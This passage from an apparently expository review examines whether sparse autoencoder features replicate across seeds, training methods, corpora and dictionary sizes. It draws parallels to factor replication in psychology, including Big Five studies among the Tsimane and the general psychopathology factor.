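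In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same Pythia model, and fewer than 2% of their features were shared across three seeds. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, but this cannot explain most of the gap, because fewer than 10% of the features had even a decoder match above 0.7. Their dictionary was twice as large as that of Lim and colleagues, which may be one reason. Training length may be another, since in Lim and colleagues' runs, among features that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. The share of features that return therefore depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, even for one layer of one model.

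### Training methods that raise agreement

Jedryszek and Crook tried to improve agreement by penalising large weights. With a small penalty on the squared weights, the shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at k = 40 the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

Adding a surviving feature's decoder vector to the model's activations changed the generated text in the expected way 13.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% for features from the ordinary SAE. But these rates cover only features with a valid description, which 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE lacked. All 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE had one. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to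 test this.

The archetypal SAEs of Fel and colleagues restrict the decoder instead. Each decoder vector must be a weighted average of real activations, which the team represents with 32,000 typical points. A relaxed version allows small deviations. On DINOv2, it raised the average matched cosine from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no change in explained variance (89.3%, compared with 89.5% for TopK).

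But the dictionary also became much less varied. Its stable rank, the total squared length of the decoder vectors divided by the amount along their strongest common direction, fell from 142 to 5.9. That one direction therefore accounts for 17% of the total, up from 0.7%. A shared component this large inflates the cosines, so some of the improvement would occur by chance.

A third approach, from *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), puts the features in order. It trains the first feature to reconstruct the activations as well as it can alone, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on. The most useful features should then come first in every run. The team compared this with Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to a few large groups of features.

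On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features, the early features of the ordered SAEs agreed more across seeds than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but the later features and the dictionary as a whole agreed less. The ordered SAEs also take more compute to train, and their reconstructions were slightly worse. They could be a poor choice for an auditor, because features for rare behaviours are likely to come late in the order.

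Ensembling uses the differences between runs without removing them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes "naive bagging", which averages the reconstructions of several SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. Averaging the reconstructions of ten SAEs is equivalent to using one SAE with all ten dictionaries and every activation divided by ten. An auditor who uses this combined SAE is less likely to miss a feature but has ten times as many to examine. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the distinct features from many runs and built more stable SAEs from them without losing explained variance.

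### Whether forced agreement is still evidence

Replication is evidence that a feature is genuine only if an accidental feature would have been less likely to return. Suppose that genuine features, which reflect something in the model, return in 90% of new runs, and accidents of training return in 10%. One successful replication then multiplies the odds that a feature is genuine by 9, raising a 50% chance to 90%. If a new training method raises the two return rates to 95% and 80%, runs agree more, but a replication multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, raising a 50% chance to 54%.

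Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, an earlier method that trains several SAEs in parallel with an objective that encourages them to converge on similar features. Agreement among these SAEs is therefore not independent evidence for their features. To get such evidence, an auditor would have to train a second group separately and compare the two.

Other methods narrow the choice of dictionary by adding an assumption, much as varimax does for factors, so runs may agree only because they share the assumption. Wang and colleagues warn that their method can suppress equally valid dictionaries if the order they impose is wrong.

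Tests with known answers can show whether the added assumption helps. On artificial data with 100 true features, the ordered SAEs' decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and checked whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, single features did this with 94% accuracy in the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% in the TopK SAE. These results are better evidence for the two methods than their agreement scores. They are still limited, because the artificial data had a clear order of frequency for the ordered SAEs to find, and nobody knows the true features of a language model.

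### Runs that are not independent

Changing the seed does not always change an SAE's initial decoder. In the example code that Fel and colleagues published for the archetypal SAE, each decoder vector starts at one of the typical points rather than at a random position. If two runs use the same typical points, their decoders start identical whatever the seed. Their high agreement may then partly reflect how little the decoder vectors moved during training.

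The Gemma Scope SAEs all shared one seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that this probably helped Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov match features between neighbouring layers in their 2024 study.

A shared starting point can produce matches even if two SAEs learn nothing in common. Suppose a decoder vector starts in the same direction in both SAEs, and training turns it by an angle θ in each, towards unrelated directions. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between the two trained vectors is about cos²θ. If each turns by 30 degrees, the cosine is 0.75, which passes the 0.7 test, as would any turn of up to 33 degrees.

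Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence that this can happen. They trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia 70M, one on each of two text collections. When both SAEs used the same seed, the average matched cosine was 0.8 and the matched features were in almost exactly the same order. Agreement was lower with different seeds. They suspect that the later features barely moved from their starting positions, and a comparison of the trained SAEs with their initial weights supports this.

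An auditor can make the same comparison whenever two SAEs may share a seed. Feature numbers are arbitrary in an ordinary SAE, so if many matched features have the same number in both, shared starting weights are the likely cause.

Data order is a subtler source of dependence between runs. Paulo and Belrose gave every run the same tokens in the same order, as did Lim and colleagues, who say that Gerasimov and colleagues did too. This isolates the effect of the seed, but it probably also makes the runs easier to match. Lim and colleagues note this as a limitation of their results, including the 64% stable fraction, and did not test whether features are still stable when the order changes.

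## Features that vary inside a subspace that returns

A feature can fail to return because the second run never learned its direction, or because the run learned the same subspace but described it with different axes. When only the axes differ, an auditor can still find the original direction by looking at several of the second run's features together.

Suppose run A has the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and run B has (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). Both pairs span the same plane. Run A reconstructs the activation (3, 1, 0) with feature activations of 3 and 1, and run B with 2.83 and 1.41. But the cosine between any feature in A and any feature in B is 0.71 or −0.71, so the features barely match at the usual cutoff of 0.7. A run C whose only feature is (0, 0, 1) cannot reconstruct anything in the plane.

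With more dimensions the mismatch can be worse. In four dimensions, a run can replace the coordinate axes with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and three other vectors whose entries are 0.5 or −0.5. No feature then has a match above 0.5, even though the two runs span the same space. This is rotational indeterminacy confined to one subspace. Sparsity normally favours one set of axes, but if the activations are spread evenly in every direction within the subspace, no set gives sparser activations than any other.

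An auditor can tell the two cases apart by projecting the missing feature onto the span of a group of features from the other run and measuring how much of its squared length remains. In the example, 100% remains with run B and 0% with run C. The group has to be limited because a whole dictionary of 16,384 features normally spans all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, and every feature would then score 100%.

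### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They then looked for each feature of one run in the other N = 95 runs. Their estimate of a feature's reappearance probability is

p̂ = X / N

where X is the number of other runs that contain at least one decoder vector with a cosine of 0.7 or more. The average was about 0.75. One-to-one matching produced almost the same matches.

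They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means a stable feature appeared in at least 91 of the other 95 runs and an unstable one in at most 4. About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% fell in between. These shares are approximate, since the paper's comparison across models gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size. They also note that the cutoffs affect both the size of each group and which features belong to it.

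Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling. Among features with accurate automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to "Tor" at the start of a word, and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

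To measure how much each group matters, the team switched off random samples of features, using four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones are less active. Switching off the unstable features hardly changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions. Switching off a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. Four times as many features at 0.18% activity produce about 1.6 times as many activations, so the comparison was, if anything, biased against this result.

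This is hard to reconcile with Delisle and Tan's finding that only 5.5% of GPT-2's 50 most important TopK features recurred. If most of the top 50 were unstable, large random samples of unstable features should have included many of them and done serious damage. The results may differ because Gerasimov and colleagues normalised the activations before training, which may have weakened the dominant direction behind Delisle and Tan's result, but neither team tested this explanation.

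### Training longer, or differently

More training does not eliminate unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

The type of SAE makes a larger difference. The table shows their results for GPT-2 with 16,384 features.

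| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
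| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k at once. Among TopK dictionaries, those that reconstruct better have more unstable features, but this trade-off does not explain the differences between designs. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80 but has a third as many unstable features.

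The unstable share of TopK features also depends on the model, layer and dictionary size. In GPT-2, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, it was never above 5%. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, it rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features.

To build more stable SAEs, the team pooled the decoder vectors of many runs, dropped any whose cosine similarity to a vector already in the pool was 0.7 or more, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 vectors that had the highest reappearance probabilities. After training on only about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. An SAE initialized with the least probable features did worse than one that started from random weights. The stable SAE scored slightly higher on automatic description (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly lower on two tests of changing the model's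 behaviour using the SAE's features.

However, some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the brief training, so the less stable directions must have some use in reconstruction. The team stresses that the method needs several trained SAEs, so it does not show that a single run could be equally stable without a tradeoff. The method also selects against rare features, which an auditor may want to keep.

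### The space that unstable features share

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features differ between runs only because each run uses different axes for the same subspace. Their first evidence is effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. Two directions with 90% and 10% of the total, for example, have an effective rank of 1.4. For equal numbers of features, the effective rank was about 620 out of 768 for stable decoder vectors and about 500 for unstable ones.

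They then tested whether this space returns. Let X_B contain the unstable decoder vectors of run B, and let P_A project onto the r directions that best capture the unstable vectors of run A. The share of B's vectors that A's directions capture is

‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖²

Averaged over all pairs of runs, A's directions were a good substitute for B's own.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because 500 dimensions is most of the space. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65% of any set of vectors on average. Any two 500-dimensional subspaces must also share at least 232 dimensions, just as two planes through the origin in three dimensions must share a line. The paper gives no random baseline for this test on GPT-2.

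In a second, more convincing test, the team trained a simple linear classifier to recognise unstable features in one run from their decoder vectors, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of its "unstable" labels with the share of unstable features it finds, was about 0.7 in both runs, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature as unstable. Unstable features therefore point towards a particular part of activation space, which is the same in every run.

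An experiment on artificial data shows how features can be unstable when they share a subspace. The true dictionary had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of 8 features. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly under every seed, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary fails the spark condition and the uniqueness theorem does not apply.

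However, different choices of axes within the plane cannot fully explain the failed matches. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced directions, a cosine of at least 0.71. If each run had placed even four well-spread features in the plane, nearly all of them would have matched. Either most runs placed fewer there, or the learned features also pointed partly out of the plane.

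The 20 true features were also still present in the data. The team took activations in which a single unstable feature was active, removed the part that the stable features explained, and grouped what was left into clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors were, although putting them into the SAE did not improve its reconstructions. So when runs disagree inside a shared subspace, one set of features may still be right, even if training misses it. The team says its results support one mechanism for instability but do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

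### Concepts on curved surfaces

Sometimes there may be no right set of features to find. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that language models represent many concepts as curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a ring and colours form a bowl, with hue varying around it. Moving an activation from Wednesday's position to Thursday's changed the model's predictions smoothly.

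An SAE can "capture" a ring with a few features that span its plane and are all active for every day, or "tile" it by giving each feature its own stretch. Nothing fixes the boundaries between tiles, so two runs may divide the ring differently and reconstruct it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason features change between seeds.

They trained five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two solutions. Each concept was spread over many more features than the dimensions of its surface required, and most of these features responded to only part of it. For calendar years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

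This is good evidence for tiling, but the main experiments do not compare seeds, and tiling a ring would rarely make a feature unstable under the usual test. If two runs each place seven features evenly round the ring, with the second run's features halfway between the first run's, the nearest features are 26 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.90. All seven count as replicated, even though one run would have a "Wednesday" feature and the other a feature for the border between Wednesday and Thursday. For a finely tiled ring, the cosine test is therefore more likely to hide a disagreement than to exaggerate one. With only three features per run, the cosine could fall to 0.5 and none would match.

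### Groups of directions as the unit

If the subspace is what returns, an SAE could learn subspaces directly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons why ordinary SAEs break up a concept with several dimensions. The first is that they need many features to cover it if only a few can be active at once. For a concept with m dimensions and k active features, where k is less than m, the number of decoder vectors grows at least as fast as

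(t/ε)^((m − k)/k)

where t is the length of the concept's contribution and ε is the largest error allowed. With three dimensions and one active feature, halving the error requires four times as many vectors.

The second reason is the L1 penalty. With the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 3) has a penalty proportional to 3 + 3 = 6. If the SAE adds the diagonal vector (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the same activation with a single feature, and the penalty is proportional to 4.24. Two vectors are enough to span the plane, but adding more can lower the penalty. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

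Their alternative, SASA, replaces single decoder vectors with groups and limits the number of active groups. On GPT-2 they used 4,096 groups of six vectors, with 20 groups active per token. A classifier using the group that best detected a family of words, such as weekdays, correctly identified which member was present 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE, also limited to six vectors. Reconstruction was slightly worse. They proved that in an idealised case with only one concept, every optimal solution uses one group and recovers the concept's subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi trained three seeds to put error bars on these scores, which shows that the method's average performance is repeatable but not that a weekday group in one run has a counterpart in the next.

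Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed a similar method for vision models, the block-sparse featurizer. It selects each block of vectors by the total strength of its activations, so rotating the vectors inside a block changes nothing. Rotational indeterminacy, which sparsity had mostly removed, therefore returns within every block. The team handles it much as a psychologist might, by choosing axes afterwards, starting with the direction along which the block's output varies most. Blocks in the vision model DINOv3 used about three dimensions on average, even when allowed 16. In an older vision model, one block covered curves of every orientation, which ordinary SAEs had divided among many features. The team suspects that blocks would suit language less well.

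In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used artificial data to test whether blocks return under new seeds. They created 128 concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present in each sample. They trained ten block-sparse featurizers that differed only in their seeds. Lines, spheres, helices and doughnut shapes nearly always had one block that recovered them well. For the other shapes, one block captured the whole shape under some seeds, while under others two blocks each captured part of it, in nearly perpendicular directions.

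Every concept was captured by a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so none was impossible to learn that way. Changing the number of blocks did not stop concepts from splitting, even when there was exactly one block per concept. With a new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for a concept, the method recovered 90% of curved shapes well, up from 77%. These results are encouraging, but Jerpelea and Ananthram had matched the block size and the number of active blocks to the data. When they trained blocks on real vision models, most of the concepts they tested were split among several blocks.

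### Why small subspaces cannot explain the most unstable features

Lim and colleagues found that crowded features return more often than isolated ones. This seems to contradict the subspace account, under which sharing a region with many other features should make a feature unstable.

A low effective rank does not imply that the features are crowded together. Each of Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries has about 1,600 unstable features. If these pointed in random directions in 500 dimensions, each feature's cosine with its ten nearest neighbours would average only about 0.13.

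The cosine test is also biased towards crowded subspaces. If a subspace has few dimensions and many features, almost any direction in it will have a match in the next run, whichever axes that run uses. The table shows how quickly this effect disappears as the dimension grows, assuming that the second run's features point in random directions within the subspace.

| Dimensions of the subspace | Chance that one random feature matches at 0.7 | Chance that at least one of 1,600 matches |
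|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.8% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 28% |
| 30 | 0.0006% | 1% |

Features that almost never return therefore cannot lie in a small shared subspace. Dividing them among many small subspaces would not explain their instability much better. With three random features in a three-dimensional block, at least one would match any given direction about 39% of the time, far above the 5% limit for an unstable feature. Rings and blocks of two to four dimensions might explain why some features return in half of the runs, but the 10% that hardly ever return must vary within a larger region or have a different explanation.

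Lim and colleagues' comparison of activations is strong evidence that crowded features return individually, although the same arithmetic could mean that they pass the test by matching any neighbour in their subspace. The team's predictions of stability were also about as accurate when they required an activation correlation of at least 0.5 in both other runs. However, the comparison covered only stable features, so it does not refute the claim that unstable ones share a subspace. Lim and colleagues also point out that two features can be active on the same text and still have different effects on the model.

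### Comparing whole factor spaces

Psychologists face the same choice of what to compare. In the earlier example of vocabulary and arithmetic tests, the congruence between any original factor and any rotated one has an absolute value of 0.71, too low to count as a match by the usual rules of thumb. But both pairs of factors span the same two-dimensional space.

For this reason, psychologists often use Procrustes rotation to bring one study's factors as close as possible to the other's before they calculate congruence. If the factors still disagree, the studies found different spaces. Agreement means that they found the same space, but the analyst still needs a reason to prefer one set of axes. Rotation also makes unrelated factors look similar, so the analyst needs to compare the congruence with Korth and Tucker's higher chance values.

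This danger is much greater with SAEs, because a rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 angles, while a rotation of two factors has only one. A fair baseline would also have to be stricter than a random subspace. Every SAE trained on the same activations has to put decoder vectors where those activations vary, so two runs could share a large subspace without having learned any of the same features. The main directions of variation in the activations, calculated without an SAE, or run A's stable features might capture run B's unstable features just as well as run A's unstable features do. In either case, the returning subspace would not be specific to the unstable features.

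The size of the subspace matters most for an auditor whose "deception" feature has disappeared in a second run. A random direction keeps about 65% of its squared length in a 500-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations, so the same result for the missing feature would not be evidence that the second run learned it. In a three-dimensional block, a random direction would keep only 0.4%. If the feature lay almost entirely inside one small block of the second run, and that block was active on the same text, the auditor would have good evidence that the second run had learned the same thing with different axes. Even then, the block might combine deception with something unrelated, since Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that contained up to three separate concepts.

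## Replication with new data, other dictionary sizes and other models

Besides changing the seed, researchers can train SAEs on other text, change the dictionary size or study another language model. For decades, psychologists have tested whether factors replicate under similar changes.

### New samples of people

The simplest test is to split the participants into two random halves, extract factors from each half and calculate the congruence between the two sets of factors. Because both halves come from the same population, disagreement points to sampling error, and agreement does not show that the factors would appear in another country.

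The analyst needs many more people when the loadings are low. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 on the same factor have a correlation of 0.64, and in a sample of 100 people the standard error of that correlation is about 0.06. With loadings of 0.4, the correlation is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.10, so noise accounts for much of the pattern in the data.

Edward Guadagnoli and Wayne Velicer confirmed this with simulations in 1988. Factors with at least four loadings above 0.6 were stable even in small samples, while factors with ten or more loadings near 0.4 needed about 150 people. In 1999 Robert MacCallum and colleagues argued against any fixed rule for the number of people per test. A hundred people can be enough if the factors explain most of each test's variance and several tests load on each factor. Otherwise the analyst may need 500 or more.

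For an SAE, the equivalent of sample size is the number of tokens on which a feature is active, so a huge corpus can still be a small sample of a rare behaviour.

### Measurement invariance

Two groups can have the same factors and still have scores that are not comparable. A fair comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that each test relates to its factor in the same way in both groups. For one test and one factor, the model within a group is

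x = ν + λξ + ε

where ν, the intercept, is the expected score of someone at zero on the factor. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes the first three of the following levels, and *Comparisons of the Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance* adds the fourth. Each level includes the requirements of the one before.

- Configural invariance: the same tests load on the same factors in every group.
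- Metric invariance: the loadings λ are equal, so analysts can compare how the factor relates to other variables.
- Scalar invariance: the intercepts ν are equal, so analysts can compare the groups' averages.
- Residual invariance: the unique factors have equal variances.

If even configural invariance fails, the tests may measure different things in different groups, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out any comparison of scores.

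Suppose a question has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, but its intercept is 3.0 in one and 3.4 in the other, perhaps because the translation is milder. People in the two countries with the same level of the trait then differ by 0.4 points on the question. An analyst who assumes equal intercepts would conclude that they differ by half a unit on the trait.

An auditor can make the same mistake by applying one SAE to a model before and after further training. Suppose a "deception" feature is active when its encoder output is more than 3 standard deviations above average. If the outputs are normally distributed, it is active on 0.13% of tokens. If further training raises every output by half a standard deviation, it is active on 0.62% of tokens, almost five times as many. The auditor might report that the model had become more deceptive, when all the outputs had only shifted by the same amount.

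### The Big Five in Bolivia and elsewhere

Psychologists have found the Big Five personality factors (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) in dozens of countries. In one study of 50 countries, average congruence was below 0.90 only in India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria. But the participants in poorer countries were mostly college students.

Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, tested 632 Tsimane adults, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon and had an average of 1.2 years of schooling. An interviewer read out 43 statements in the Tsimane language, and participants rated how well each described them. The team then rotated the Tsimane factors towards those of 2,793 American students, which favours agreement, but the average congruence was only 0.62 and no factor scored above 0.68.

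Several obvious explanations did not account for the low congruence. Congruence was 0.58 for people who had been to school and 0.63 for those who had not. Correcting for a tendency to agree with every statement left it at 0.60. Removing the reverse-worded statements raised it to 0.76, still well below 0.90. When 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves, congruence was 0.56.

Two other factors, one combining sociability with kindness and the other describing hard work, did replicate between self-ratings and spouse ratings, with congruences of 0.89 and 0.91. The Tsimane may also have understood the statements differently. "Reserved" loaded in the same direction as "talkative", probably because people took it to mean not boasting.

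The Tsimane might have a different personality structure, or the questionnaire might work badly in face-to-face interviews. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues helped separate these explanations in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (2019). They compared answers to the same 15 questions from household surveys and from a website in the same 14 countries. Average congruence with American data was 0.73 in the surveys and 0.90 on the website. In Vietnam, the figures were 0.69 and 0.98. Sri Lanka was the only country where congruence was lower on the website.

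If national culture were the main cause, the factors should have failed to replicate in the website data too. The website's users were younger and better educated, but education doesn't seem to explain the gap between the website and survey results, because congruence was still 0.73 among survey participants who had been to college. When interviewers were assigned at random in Kenya, differences between them accounted for 9% of the variation in the personality scores.

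These results weaken the case for a distinct Tsimane personality structure. In the six other surveys that used the full 44-question version, average congruence was 0.67, not much higher than the 0.62 among the Tsimane. One interviewer conducted all the Tsimane self-rating interviews, so differences between interviewers cannot explain the Tsimane figure, but other effects of face-to-face interviews could.

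Even when the factors replicate, countries' average scores may not be comparable. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a 19-country study in which a short Big Five questionnaire reached configural and metric invariance but not full scalar invariance.

### A general factor whose loadings shift

People with one psychiatric disorder often have others. Some researchers explain this with a general factor of psychopathology, p, which plays much the same role for disorders as g does for mental tests. Levin-Aspenson, Watson and colleagues looked for p in three large datasets in *What Is the General Factor of Psychopathology?* (2021). Their models generally fitted well and the p factors had high congruence, but the interpretation of p varied with the sample and the method. They concluded that p has no clear definition that carries over between studies.

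*On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* (Pettersson, 2025) disputes this conclusion. Two of the datasets were community surveys, and their p factors had a congruence above 0.95. The third came from psychiatric outpatients, and many diagnoses in it had loadings below 0.40. But 72% of the outpatients had major depression, compared with 16% to 18% of survey respondents. This selection may have weakened the relationships among diagnoses, whose average correlation was 0.18 in the clinic and about 0.37 in the surveys. The loadings may therefore have shifted because of who was in the sample.

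Pettersson also found congruences of at least 0.99 among four cohorts of Swedish men, each with more than 300,000 members, but the ordinary correlations between the cohorts' loadings ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. High congruence is easy to get for p because nearly every disorder loads positively on it.

Another of Pettersson's tests shows that the pattern of loadings can have little effect on people's scores. In Swedish data on 14 diagnoses, depression had the highest loading, 0.79, and eating disorders had the lowest, 0.47. Pettersson reversed the order of the loadings, giving eating disorders the highest and depression the lowest. People's scores on the original and reversed factors still correlated at 0.93 or higher. If the 14 loadings were evenly spaced, the two lists would have a congruence of 0.95, high enough for the factors to count as nearly the same.

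This supports Pettersson's argument that p scores are robust, but it also means that researchers can learn little from them about what p is. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* likewise found very high correlations among p factors from different statistical models. Researchers could agree on everyone's score and still disagree about whether depression or eating disorders are more central to p.

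### Training on other text

The outpatients' depression has a close counterpart in SAEs. If a feature contributes the same amount on every token, the SAE's constant offset, c, can replace it. An SAE trained only on medical text may therefore have no "medicine" feature, even though the language model still represents medicine. An auditor who trains an SAE only on examples of deception could lose the "deception" feature in the same way.

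But an SAE trained on narrow text can also use more of its features for specialised concepts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The team argues that an SAE trained on general text uses most of its limited number of features for common patterns.

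The training text can also affect agreement between seeds. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs are less stable when the text is unfamiliar to the language model. They had each model generate text, then compared SAEs trained on that text with SAEs trained on three collections of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of features with a one-to-one decoder match of at least 0.7 between two seeds.

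| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

FLAN did worst in both models, but in the smaller model the other three datasets gave almost identical results. Ordinary web text usually did slightly better than the model's own text. On Llama 3.2 3B, for example, 22% of features matched with either of two web collections, and 18% matched with the model's own text. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, then, and Cho and colleagues suggest that web text does well because it is diverse. They used only two seeds for each combination, so small differences mean little.

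For GPT-2, two seeds agreed on 54% of features with the Pile, a large text collection, and on 52% with the web collection FineWeb. These figures compare seeds within one corpus. To test whether features recur when the corpus changes, a researcher needs at least two seeds on each of two corpora. If a Pile run and a FineWeb run agreed on 50% of features, the change of corpus would hardly matter, but it would matter a great deal if they agreed on only 20%. The runs on different corpora should also have different seeds, because shared starting weights can create matches.

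If a feature reappears when a second SAE is trained on different text, it is not specific to one corpus. If it does not reappear, an auditor can run the first SAE's encoder on the second corpus to see how often the feature is active there. If it is rarely active, the second SAE had few examples to learn from, and the failure mainly reflects the data. If it is often active, the second SAE had many examples but represented those activations differently, so the failure reflects the method. Neither result shows that the language model lacks the concept.

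### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Looking for two broad personality factors instead of five is equivalent to using a smaller dictionary. Psychologists who do this often find one factor that combines extraversion with openness, and another that combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism. They do not usually treat this as a failure to replicate the Big Five, because the broad factors summarise the narrow ones.

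In 2006 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed a way to map such hierarchies from the top down. The analyst extracts one component, then two, then three, and correlates people's scores at each level with their scores at the next. Because Goldberg used principal components, each broad component is an exact weighted sum of the narrower components at the next level.

SAEs of different sizes have no such guarantee, because each one learns its own dictionary. A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In 2023 Anthropic researchers found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, including one for the digits and one for the letters.

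The usual matching methods can give misleading results when a feature splits. Suppose a small dictionary has an "animal" feature where a large one has "dog" and "cat" features. Each narrow decoder vector is the sum of the "animal" direction and a specific part that is orthogonal to it and 0.75 times as long, so both vectors have a cosine of 0.80 with "animal". Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with "animal", but one-to-one matching leaves one out. If the specific parts were 1.1 times as long as the shared part, the cosines would fall to 0.67 and neither feature would match, although each would still contain the whole "animal" direction.

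Feature absorption is harder to notice, because a general feature survives but develops exceptions, as in the earlier dictionary where "animal" was inactive on text about dogs. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found the same problem in features for a word's first letter. A feature for words starting with "s" could fail on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had taken over that information. The general feature can keep the same label and almost the same decoder vector, so an auditor could think it had replicated perfectly. A "deception" feature might miss financial fraud, for example, if another feature had absorbed that case.

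Leask and colleagues developed a technique called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error, so they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Others repeated information it already had and were useful only as replacements for its own features. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and splitting could not explain all the differences between the two dictionaries.

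They also tested whether the features of a large SAE are basic units by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the first SAE's decoder vectors. The meta-SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts related to scientists, Germany and famous people. Features of large SAEs could often be written as combinations of features from smaller ones. However, a meta-SAE for GPT-2 explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so many of its breakdowns leave out a lot.

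Even a very large dictionary can be incomplete. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a feature's sensitivity to dictionary size should count against it depends on what the auditor wants to measure. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) distinguishes changes that should leave a measured quantity the same from changes that redefine it. If an auditor wants a general detector of deception, the detector should respond to the same text at every dictionary size, even if it has to combine several features. If the auditor claims to have found one of the model's basic units, and the feature splits in a larger dictionary, the split is evidence against that claim. A feature that appears at several dictionary sizes is less likely to result from the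 choice of one size, but it could still be a combination of smaller parts.

### Other language models

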